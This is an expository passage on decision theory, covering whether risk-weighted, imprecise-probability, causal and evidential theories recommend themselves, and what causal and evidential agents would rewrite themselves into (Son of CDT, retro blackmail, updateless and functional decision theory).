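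His lecture gives an example in which it does. An agent with R(p) = p³ is 50% confident that Paolini will win. It declines a bet that gains 2 if she wins and loses 1 if she doesn't. If it is then offered the reverse bet, which loses 1 if she wins and gains 2 if she doesn't, it declines that too and misses the certain gain of 1 from accepting both. But suppose the next offer is equally likely to be the reverse bet or the first bet again. Accepting both offers could then lose 2, and the agent prefers its policy of always declining to any other policy it could carry out.

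To see whether risk-weighted theory fails more widely, Pettigrew considers an agent that knows only that it will face a problem with two options and two states. It treats all utilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely and has a credence of 0.3 in one state. Its risk function is R(p) = pᵐ, so it seeks risk when m is below 1 and avoids risk when m is above 1.

| The agent's own m | Values of m it ranks above its own | Does it prefer expected utility theory (m = 1)? |
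|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.03 | Yes |
| 1 | None | It already uses it |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2 | No |

Every agent except the neutral one would prefer a less extreme attitude to risk. But the cautious agents do not go as far as preferring expected utility theory, so the earlier example with problems A and B is unusual in that respect.

Pettigrew and colleagues later tried nine credences, 15 values of m other than 1, and 25 ways of spreading probability over the utilities. In every combination, the agent strictly preferred some other rule to its own. They have no general proof, so a defender could still look for expectations under which the theory passes.

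The preferred rule can also be further from neutral than the agent's own. Suppose that Verity now has R(p) = p² and will have to decide whether to buy a £10 bet on Paolini at an unknown price, with every price from £0 to £10 equally likely. Once she knows the price, she will pay up to £10 × R(1/3), or about £1.11. Before she knows it, the risk-weighted value of a policy of buying whenever the price is at most a fraction x of the prize is −(5/9)x² + (2/27)x³, as a fraction of the prize. This is negative for every x above 0, so she would rather delegate the decision to someone who never bets. Pettigrew reports a similar result, in which an agent with m = 2 and a credence of 0.3 prefers m = 2.1 for several distributions of the price.

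### Rules for imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should not have precise credences. They represent its beliefs with a set of probability functions, such as all those that give rain a probability between 30% and 40%. There are several rules for making decisions with such a set.

| Rule | When it rules an option out |
|---|---|
| Γ-Maximin | Another option has a higher minimum expected utility across the set |
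| Γ-Maxi | Another option does better on the minimum or the maximum expected utility, and no worse on either |
| Global Dominance | Another option's minimum exceeds this option's maximum |
| E-Admissibility | Every function in the set ranks some other option higher |
| Maximality | There is one particular option that every function ranks higher |

In his 2022 blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, Pettigrew reported that all five rules failed his test for an agent whose credence ranges from 30% to 40%. By each rule's standard, the agent would do better to adopt a precise credence of 35% and maximize expected utility. In a 2023 paper, he found similar failures for other ranges, though Global Dominance failed only for some of them.

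These calculations assumed that an agent picks at random when its rule permits several options. This assumption matters a great deal for E-Admissibility and Maximality, which often permit many options. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore revised the verdict in 2025. An agent can follow either rule by choosing one probability function from its set and using it to maximize expected utility in every problem. Both rules permit this strategy, so neither undermines itself completely.

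But E-Admissibility does rule out some strategies that consist entirely of choices it permits. Suppose the agent's set contains just two functions, which give a proposition X probabilities of 40% and 60%. In one problem, the agent chooses between £10 for sure and £20 if X is false. In a second, it chooses between £10 for sure and £20 if X is true. The safe option is permissible in each problem. If the agent could face either problem, though, always playing safe is an impermissible strategy, because gambling has the higher expected payoff in the first problem under the 40% function and in the second under the 60% function. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how an agent that coordinates its choices this way differs from one that picks a precise credence. The lecture calls theories like this "weakly self-undermining", because only some of the strategies that fit them are impermissible.

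A version of an example by Daniel Ellsberg shows a more serious flaw in Γ-Maximin. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will draw one ball and is equally likely to face either of these decision problems.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Problem 1, option F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Problem 2, option E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
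| Problem 2, option F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

In problem 1, the minimum expected payoff is £3.33 for E and £1 for F, because there may be no black balls. In problem 2, it is £4.33 for E and £6.67 for F. Γ-Maximin therefore requires E in the first problem and F in the second. Whatever the color of the ball, this strategy pays an average of £5 over the two problems, and the opposite strategy pays £6. The only strategy Γ-Maximin permits is therefore impermissible by its own standard.

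### Why passing proves little

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis applied a similar test to methods for learning from evidence. Such a method can be used to estimate the accuracy of other methods and of itself. Lewis called a method immodest if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any rival, and argued that it would be unreasonable to adopt one that isn't. He compared a method that fails this test to the magazine *Consumer Bulletin* advising its readers to buy *Consumer Reports* instead. After such advice, he wrote, "you could not possibly trust Consumer Bulletin completely".

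Lewis also saw that immodesty is not enough. He considered a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which combine observed frequencies with an initial assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest. But sometimes it is the one that uses observed frequencies alone. After drawing a single red ball from an urn, someone using this method would be certain the next would be red too.

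Maximin shows the same weakness in decision theories. Suppose the agent might face a problem in which every option has a utility of 0, the lowest possible, in some state. Then every theory has a worst case of 0. Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases, so it permits using any theory, including itself. It passes even though it requires choosing £1 for sure over a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p, as Pettigrew points out in his first blog post.

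Maximin can also permit an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Pettigrew adds a clause that forbids this, and the amended theory, Maximin+, still passes. A rival could rule it out only by doing at least as well in every state and better in some. To do that, the rival would have to pick, in some problem, an option that was never worse than Maximin+'s choice and sometimes better. The new clause ensures that no such option exists.

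A theory can most easily pass its own test by forbidding nothing. Pettigrew mentions the theory that every available option is permissible. It permits its own use, since it permits everything, but it gives no guidance. Expected utility theory's success is more impressive because the theory rules out so much.

### Whether failing is fatal

Pettigrew claims that failing the test makes a theory incorrect, but not that passing makes it correct. He argues that if a self-undermining theory were correct, it would permit exactly the options that are rationally permissible. Since it forbids its own use, it would then be irrational to use the correct theory of rationality, which he considers absurd.

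In some cases, it would not be absurd for the correct decision theory to recommend using a different one. The correct theory might take too much time or effort to apply, but Pettigrew excludes this by assuming that the agent can follow any theory perfectly without spending time or effort. Newcomb's problem is harder to exclude, because causal theorists think it is rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction, even though they think two-boxing is rational later. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore suggest only that the correct theory should not recommend against itself when the choice of strategy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems arise or what the options are worth.

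A defender of risk-weighted theory could reject even this limited claim. In the example with problems A and B, the theory forbids planning to take the sure 1 but requires taking it once the agent knows it faces A. The agent's situation differs between the two cases, so the verdicts don't contradict each other. Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle will say the verdicts should match, because B pays the same either way. But anyone who sides with Allais has already rejected that principle. Pettigrew wanted a test that would avoid a stalemate over such intuitions, and it is not clear that this one does.

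The conflict is still awkward for the agent. Before learning that it faced A, it would pay up to 0.1875 to commit itself to the coin. Afterward, it would pay up to 0.25 to get out of the commitment, though neither its goals nor its beliefs about the coin had changed.

Pettigrew and colleagues consider some ways to avoid the conflict. One is to say that risk-weighted theory applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices between strategies. They reply that its supporters present it as a general theory, whose verdicts depend only on the probabilities and utilities involved. Any choice between strategies has exactly the same probabilities and utilities as some ordinary choice.

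Another option is to change how the agent updates its credences, so that it later wants to do what it planned. In the example, the agent would have to raise its credence that the coin will land on the winning side from 50% to about 58%, just because it had learned that it faced problem A. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it a serious drawback.

The agent could also use its theory once, to choose a strategy, and then stick to that strategy even when it would prefer not to. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Pettigrew lists it among the standard defenses against arguments from certain loss. A resolute agent would take the coin in problem A. Resolute choice removes the conflict between plan and action, but requires the agent to choose an option that its theory ranks lower at the time.

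### Causal and evidential decision theory

Pettigrew's theorem does not cover CDT or EDT, which he left for future work in 2023. The proof fails at step 3, which requires that the agent's chance of facing each problem not depend on which theory it uses. That may be false when a predictor responds to the agent's theory.

Meacham had already examined both theories in 2010. He compares complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. A theory recommends itself if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest.

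Meacham argues that some failures should not count against a theory. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten this by the time it can bet. EDT may then rank a strategy of always betting on heads above what the agent will actually do, but only because the agent will forget. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar may know that she would start drinking if she went. She should stay at home, although going and not drinking would be better if she could keep to that strategy. Changes in an agent's goals cause similar failures. Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe that they will update correctly on their evidence, keep the same goals, and very probably follow the theory.

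Under these conditions, EDT still fails in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where it ranks always taking one box above its own strategy. For CDT, Meacham uses Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, halving the interval between offers so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating a piece gives Eve a utility equal to its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, and leaving has a utility of −10.

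Eve believes that her decision about each piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. When Satan offers her the first piece, she reasons that if she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she is going to accept only finitely many, taking it won't do any harm. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had taken the first 100 pieces and refused the rest, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. CDT ranks that strategy far above the one its followers carry out.

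No strategy is best in this case, because whatever finite number of pieces Eve plans to take, one more would be slightly better. When there is no best option, Meacham permits any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit. CDT's own strategy falls short of that limit by about 10, so it fails even this relaxed standard. An evidential agent who also regards the decisions as independent will take every piece too, so the case does not favor EDT.

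Satan's Apple requires infinitely many decisions, so someone could dismiss it as a puzzle about infinity. Meacham counts the failures of CDT and EDT only as a preliminary reason to look for another rule, and notes that both theories pass in these cases if the agent can bind itself to a strategy in advance. Pettigrew's lecture raises the broader worry that every theory for problems in which acts bear on the state of the world may be self-undermining. If so, his original argument would imply that neither CDT nor EDT is correct. The limited version from *Choosing How to Choose* would not imply this, at least in cases like Newcomb's problem, where how an agent chooses affects what it has to choose from.

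## Working out what causal and evidential agents would rewrite themselves into

Pettigrew and Meacham tested whether a theory would recommend itself. If an agent's theory fails that test and the agent can rewrite its own code, the agent has to use the failing theory to choose a replacement. Soares and Fallenstein worked out which replacement a CDT agent would choose, and found that it depends on when the agent can rewrite itself.

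### A causal agent before and after copying

The main example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player cares only about its own payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent starts out using CDT and knows that events will happen in this order:

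1. The agent has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
2. Someone makes an exact copy of the agent.
3. Each of the two agents has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
4. The two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, the agent compares the effects of keeping its code and changing it. Both players will run whatever code it has at step 2. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop using CDT. This holds even if the copy is imperfect. If the copy makes the same move as the agent only 90% of the time, cooperating brings an average of 1.8 and defecting brings 1.2.

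Now suppose the agent misses its chance at step 1. At step 3, the other player already exists, and the agent can't change the other player's code by changing its own. Let p be the agent's credence that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. The other player reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

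Both players can see that they run the same code in the same situation and so will make the same choice. A CDT agent gives this fact no weight because neither choice causes the other. Ignoring the other player's choice is correct for a programmer who can rewrite just one of the two agents after the copying. She should make that agent defect, because the other will stay as it is. At step 3, a CDT agent reasons like this programmer, even though the other player is making the same decision.

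The agent has the same preferences at step 3 as at step 1, but at step 3 it treats fewer things as open to its influence. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, this target drifts, because at step 1 the agent looks for the policy with the best effects from step 1 onward, and at step 3 for the one with the best effects from step 3 onward. The agent at step 1 can foresee this drift and has a reason to prevent it.

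*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, gives an example of how the drift could cost an agent money. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, a causal agent might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the other box empty.

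A causal theorist can reply that the agent has not changed its mind. It always preferred $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. It hired the assistant to influence the predictor and has no use for the assistant after the prediction. Yudkowsky considers this reply and proposes testing instead whether the timing of a decision affects what the agent ends up with. People who take one box get the million whether they resolved to do so in advance or decided on the spot, so the causal agent is inconsistent by his test. But he expects causal theorists to answer that those who resolved early caused the million to be there, while the others merely received it. He therefore falls back on a claim he hopes they will accept, that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would prefer to have a different decision algorithm.

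### The successor called Son of CDT

The copying example generalizes. Suppose a causal agent gets its first chance to rewrite itself and can adopt any policy for the rest of its existence. CDT ranks the policies by the effects of adopting them at that moment. The choice of policy affects the forecast of a predictor that will read the agent's code later, but not a forecast that has already been made.

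The following table applies this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Here q is the agent's credence that an earlier forecast led the predictor to fill the box.

| When the predictor examines the agent | Value of a successor that takes one box | Value of a successor that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| After the rewrite | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Before the rewrite | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

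The best successor by CDT's standard takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the second. More generally, it takes account of predictions and copies that the rewrite can still affect, and treats earlier ones as CDT does. Writers often call this successor "Son of CDT".

Arbital illustrates the rule with an agent that becomes able to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and meets a predictor at 9 a.m. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain at 8 a.m., the successor takes one box. If the scan took place at 6 a.m., the successor takes both, even though the predictor foresaw the rewrite and knew which rule the agent would be using at 9 a.m. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the successor cooperates with a clone made after 7 a.m. but defects against one made earlier, even though the earlier clone also became able to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and adopted the same rule.

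The time of day is shorthand for whether the rewrite causally affects the predictor's information. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a predictor that studies the original causal agent and works out which successor it would write. The successor then takes both boxes. It would do so even if the predictor worked at noon from an archived copy of the old code, because the rewrite at 7 a.m. did not affect the archive.

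According to the same entry, any further agents the successor creates will also use the original dividing line, because the successor judges every later change by what the agent could influence at 7 a.m., the time of the rewrite. By that measure, its policy is already the best available, so moving the line could only make things worse. Son of CDT is therefore reflectively stable, whereas CDT is not, because an agent that keeps using CDT redraws the line at the present moment each time it makes a decision.

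A causal agent does not expect to gain anything by building a successor with no dividing line, which would take one box however early the predictor had made its forecast. If the forecast is already in place, the agent thinks that the box is full with probability q whichever successor it builds, so it expects a successor that takes both boxes to come away with $1,000 more. The argument for removing the line is that agents that always take one box usually find it full, but CDT leaves that correlation out of the calculation.

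This description of the successor applies only to decision-determined problems, in which it makes no difference how an agent reaches its decisions. In other problems, a causal agent could rewrite itself into almost anything. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent with access to its own code could save her by adding an exception for that one choice.

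### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a story about blackmail to show how much money an agent could lose because of the dividing line. A computer program has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher can perfectly predict the behavior of any program whose source code she has. She can release a virus that will cost her and the program at least $150 million each, unless the program sends her $100 million within a day. She doesn't want to lose money, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay.

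Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a program that uses CDT pays. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. If the program could rewrite itself before she obtained its code, it would make itself refuse all such demands. She would read the new code and not release the virus, so the rewrite would save the program $100 million.

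In the version called retro blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original source code. The program can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and uses the original code to predict what the program will do. The program considers a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

| What the researcher has predicted | Loss with the patch | Loss without the patch |
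|---|---|---|
| The program will refuse | $0 | $0 |
| The program will pay | $150 million | $100 million |

A causal agent reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on how its original code behaves when she analyzes it, and that patching itself now won't change that. If she has predicted a refusal, she won't release the virus, whether or not the agent patches itself. If she has predicted payment, she will release it, and paying will be cheaper than refusing. The patch can't help and might cost an extra $50 million, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this too, so she releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million.

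The agent might even pay to avoid the patch. If c is its credence that the researcher has predicted payment, the patch adds c × $50 million to its expected losses. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently be certain of this prediction, and would then pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch. With the $100 million for the researcher, it would lose $149 million in total, while an agent inclined to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

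An agent of this second kind reasons that the researcher is analyzing a program just like itself, so if it accepts the patch, that program will too, and she will never release the virus.

A causal agent cannot solve the problem by rewriting itself sooner. Its original code already exists, and the rewrite does not affect what someone will find by analyzing that code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent would decline the patch even if the researcher had not yet obtained the code. Anyone who obtains an old copy could therefore exploit the agent's successors.

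The argument requires the researcher to rely on the old code. If she would also inspect the current code before releasing the virus, installing the patch would cause her to hold back, so a causal agent would install it. This gives such an agent good reason to publish its current code whenever potential blackmailers would take notice. But a blackmailer who understood this would have an equally good reason not to look at the code.

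Similar problems could arise in ordinary bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Arbital argues that if the players know each other's code, a causal agent will end up with only $1 against an opponent that takes account of how its own policy affects predictions. For example, if the opponent will reject anything less than $9, the causal agent does best by offering $9. If the opponent adopted this policy after studying the causal agent's original code, a successor built later would treat the policy as settled and also offer $9. The successor might avoid this by concealing its origin, because the opponent has to know which agents are the causal agent's successors.

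### What an evidential agent would become

EDT does not ignore correlations of this kind, but it has a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate it with another blackmail case, involving a possible scandal. A wealthy program has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor of the program, finds out whether there will be a scandal. She sends the program a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations:

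- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the program will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the program will refuse.

The message explains these rules but does not reveal which situation is the real one.

An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while conditional on refusing there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying the researcher has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

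Before any message arrives, the evidential agent would rather be an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein do not calculate what each policy costs, but each cost follows from their figures.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a message comes | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
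| Refuse if a message comes | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

At this stage, adopting a policy of refusing is not evidence of a scandal, because the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whether or not the agent adopts it. EDT therefore favors that policy by $99.6 million, and an evidential agent that saw the problem coming would rewrite itself to follow it. If the message arrives first, the agent will reject the same rewrite, because a decision to refuse would then be conclusive evidence of a scandal.

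The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let s be the probability of the bad event, L the loss it would cause and d the researcher's demand. A policy of paying costs (1 − s)d + sL in expectation and a policy of refusing costs sL, so refusing is cheaper by (1 − s)d. Yet once the message has arrived, an evidential agent pays whenever d is less than L. In Arbital's version, the owner of an apartment complex receives a letter about termites that asks for $1,000. The damage would cost about $1,000,000, but refusing is the better policy however likely the termites are.

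Agents who refuse to pay receive the message only 0.4% of the time. An evidential theorist could correctly point out that, among agents who do receive it, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million. But this comparison holds fixed what the agent knows when it chooses, and comparing agents that way always favors EDT.

Yudkowsky gives an example without blackmail, which he calls Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a study drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. The first soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second creates one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000. Participants then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

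After drinking the soda, an evidential agent values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at (0.1 × $1,000,000) + $1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. But if it can commit to a flavor before it drinks, its choice is not evidence about which soda it will get. Chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so it commits to vanilla.

It is therefore too late for a causal agent to rewrite itself once it can no longer influence the relevant prediction, and too late for an evidential agent once it has learned something that makes the rewrite bad news. The blog post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* explains that their successors consequently treat predictions made before the rewrite differently (UDT is updateless decision theory). An evidential agent can treat its own rewrite as evidence of what an earlier predictor forecast,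 so its successor can take such forecasts into account.

In the retro blackmail case, an evidential agent expects to lose nothing given that it accepts the patch, because it then expects the researcher to have predicted a refusal. It expects to lose $100 million given that it declines, so it accepts the patch, which a causal agent would pay to avoid. Rewriting does not help either agent if the trouble starts before the agent can rewrite itself. For example, an evidential agent that already has the researcher's message about the scandal by then will pay her.

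### Would both agents imitate a timeless one?

Before Soares and Fallenstein's paper, Yudkowsky had made a more optimistic claim about his own timeless decision theory. A timeless agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. He claimed that if a causal or evidential agent can either stay as it is or modify itself to imitate a timeless agent, it will choose to imitate one on a large class of problems.

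His argument uses an idealized agent called Gloria, who faces only decision-determined problems and knows exactly how each one works. She makes the type of decision that leads to the highest expected payoff. A timeless agent with the same knowledge would behave as she does.

Reena is a causal agent who can make irrevocable resolutions. If she knows that a problem like Newcomb's is coming but not which one, she can't commit to a particular act, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If the problem might arrive without warning, she can make the same resolution about every decision-determined problem she meets. CDT already gives Gloria's answer in problems where payoffs depend only on the acts that agents actually perform, so Reena's resolution turns her into Gloria.

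The resolution appeals to Reena because it changes both what she will do and what later predictors will expect her to do. Yudkowsky says less about evidential agents. He argues that Elan, an evidential agent who cares only about outcomes, would see no difference between two algorithms that always lead to the same payoffs. This explains why Elan has no special attachment to EDT, but it doesn't show that he would choose to become Gloria.

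Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument does not cover problems like the alphabetical boxes, where the method of choosing matters in itself, or agents that value their own way of thinking highly enough. He mentions that Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and imagines a causal agent so proud of its rationality that no sum of money could persuade it to change. He also knew of no formal framework for calculating the expected utility of abstract decision algorithms, so he could show only for specific problems that an agent would prefer to rewrite itself.

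The most important limit is timing. Yudkowsky writes that the causal agent's "blind spot" reproduces itself once the predictor has moved. The agent recognizes that it should have changed its algorithm before the prediction, but thinks that changing it now would achieve nothing. He compares this agent to Abby, who chooses sensibly unless she has exactly four options, in which case she always picks the alphabetically first. If she compares her algorithm with one alternative, she can see that it is faulty and replace it. But if she has to choose among four algorithms, the fault may affect that choice too and lead her to keep the one she has.

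He also describes a version with higher stakes, in which a black hole is heading for Earth. The open box contains a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it. The closed box contains a device with a 99% chance of success if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A thoroughly causal agent still takes both boxes, though it agrees that Earth would have been better off if the agent had considered the problem sooner.

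Retro blackmail shows that Reena's most general resolution covers too many problems. She has no causal reason to imitate Gloria in problems where the prediction was based on information her resolution cannot affect. If she can word her resolution as she likes, she will exclude those problems and become Son of CDT.

But Yudkowsky's claim concerns an agent with only two options, and in that form it is plausible. Suppose a causal agent expects to face Newcomb's problem once and assigns probability r to the predictor examining it after the rewrite. By the figures in the earlier table, imitating a timeless agent gains $979,000 if the examination comes after the rewrite and loses $1,000 if it came before, so imitation is better when r exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. Above that threshold, the agent would accept a fully timeless successor, but it would prefer Son of CDT if that were available.

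### The dispute over the successor

People disagree about whether any of this is a problem. Some argue that it isn't, because choosing a successor is just another choice, and someone who trusts a theory to make choices should trust it to make this one too. If they don't trust the theory, they have reason to worry about everything else the agent does as well. Critics respond that the successor is harder to understand than the original agent, because one has to work out what the agent will build and then what the new agent will do. But this is also true of anything else an agent might build, so it doesn't show that the successor will choose badly.

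Arbital makes a stronger case against Son of CDT. The causal view needs one account of rational choice and another, more complicated account of the algorithm a rational agent would impose on its future self. A theory that treated early and late predictions alike would need only one account. Arbital finds the line between early and late predictions suspicious, and compares it to a rule that says to follow the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, where one should believe whatever Fred says. The entry concedes that simplicity and stability aren't sufficient, since "always choose the alphabetically first option" has both. It therefore also relies on the claim that agents that don't draw this line do well in a wider range of problems.

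A causal theorist can answer that the dividing line is not arbitrary, because it separates what the agent could affect when it rewrote itself from what it could not, and under CDT this distinction matters in every decision. The causal theorist can also deny that retro blackmail counts against the successor, on the grounds that the agent's current choice did not influence the researcher's prediction and the agent did the best it could in a bad situation.

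The argument from trust therefore convinces only someone who already accepts CDT's treatment of past predictions. Anyone who thinks it is a mistake to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will think Son of CDT preserves that mistake, so how an agent would rewrite itself does not settle which side is right.

The designer of a new agent is in a different position, because the agent's original code does not exist yet and the designer's choices will affect what every later blackmailer finds in it. Even a designer who accepts CDT therefore has a causal reason to build an agent that refuses retro blackmail, but an agent that starts out with CDT will never make that change for itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot rely on the machine to repair its decision theory, even if they have given it the right preferences.

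## Looking for a theory that would keep itself

An agent that starts with CDT will not repair its treatment of past predictions, so a designer who wants it repaired has to start with a different theory. Most candidates have the agent choose a whole policy from a fixed point of view and then follow it, instead of judging each act afresh.

### Approving a rule and keeping it

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only such successors. A satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, uses a rule that is consistent but not stable, because it would also approve a successor with a different rule if that plan met the threshold.

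Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent can build one of two successors. One is another satisficer, with an expected utility of 12. The other is a maximizer, which always picks the best available plan and has an expected utility of 20. Both figures exceed 10, so the agent's rule allows either choice. The rule is reflectively consistent, but it is not reflectively stable, because it also allows the agent to replace it with a maximizer.

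CDT isn't even consistent for an agent that expects predictors to examine its successor, whereas Son of CDT is stable.

### Following the plan one would have made

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the approach. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000.

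Once the agent is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because the ride is over. An agent that knows it will keep the money can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it behind. The agent can easily compare the expected losses in advance.

| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver is mistaken (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
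| Keep the money | Left behind, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

A policy-selecting agent makes this comparison even if it is already in the city, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent loses nothing in ordinary problems, where the best policy is usually to act on one's observations as CDT or EDT would.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, with the million in place of the rescue. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because the desert is more vivid, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

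Meacham proposed a general rule of this kind, called cohesive decision theory. He was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had argued that disasters like Eve's in Satan's Apple don't count against standard decision theory, because she would have avoided disaster if she could have bound herself to a plan. Meacham objects that this only means she would have been fine in a different situation. He prefers a rule that tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do. The value of a strategy S is

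CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. The term ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w if the agent follows S, and it has a causal and an evidential reading. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that this strategy assigns to the problem it actually faces.

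The rule requires no willpower or earlier planning, so an agent that never thought about hitchhiking before it reached the city would still pay. The agent also doesn't ignore what it has learned, because its current credences are part of the decision problem and a strategy can assign different acts to different credences.

Both readings of the formula have flaws. The causal version amounts to Son of CDT with the dividing line at the start of the agent's existence, so its users still take both boxes if the predictor acted before then. Soares and Fallenstein find that a policy-selecting version of CDT also pays in retro blackmail. The evidential version can take account of such early predictions, but it gives equal weight to every other correlation, so it recommends not smoking if smokers' strategies are evidence of the lesion.

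### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, published on the blog Less Wrong in 2009, combines policy selection with a different way of working out what would happen. The agent imagines its decision algorithm giving a different output, rather than one body acting differently while everything else stays the same. The different output changes what happens wherever that algorithm runs.

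Functional decision theory uses the same idea. Arbital gives a version in which the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(o if the algorithm outputs π) × U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, and then does whatever π assigns to its observations.

The word "if" stands for a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both displays depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colors are merely correlated, and buying a green calculator for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

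On this view, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, and the lesion in the smoking problem is like the color. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore takes one box and smokes, while CDT and the standard form of EDT each recommend only one of these. The agent also refuses to pay in retro blackmail, because it treats the researcher's analysis of its old code as another run of the same algorithm.

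### One-boxing from causal premises

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that complaining that irrationality is rewarded was itself a sign of poor rationality.

He explains his solution with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you realize this, it seems you can't sincerely form the intention.

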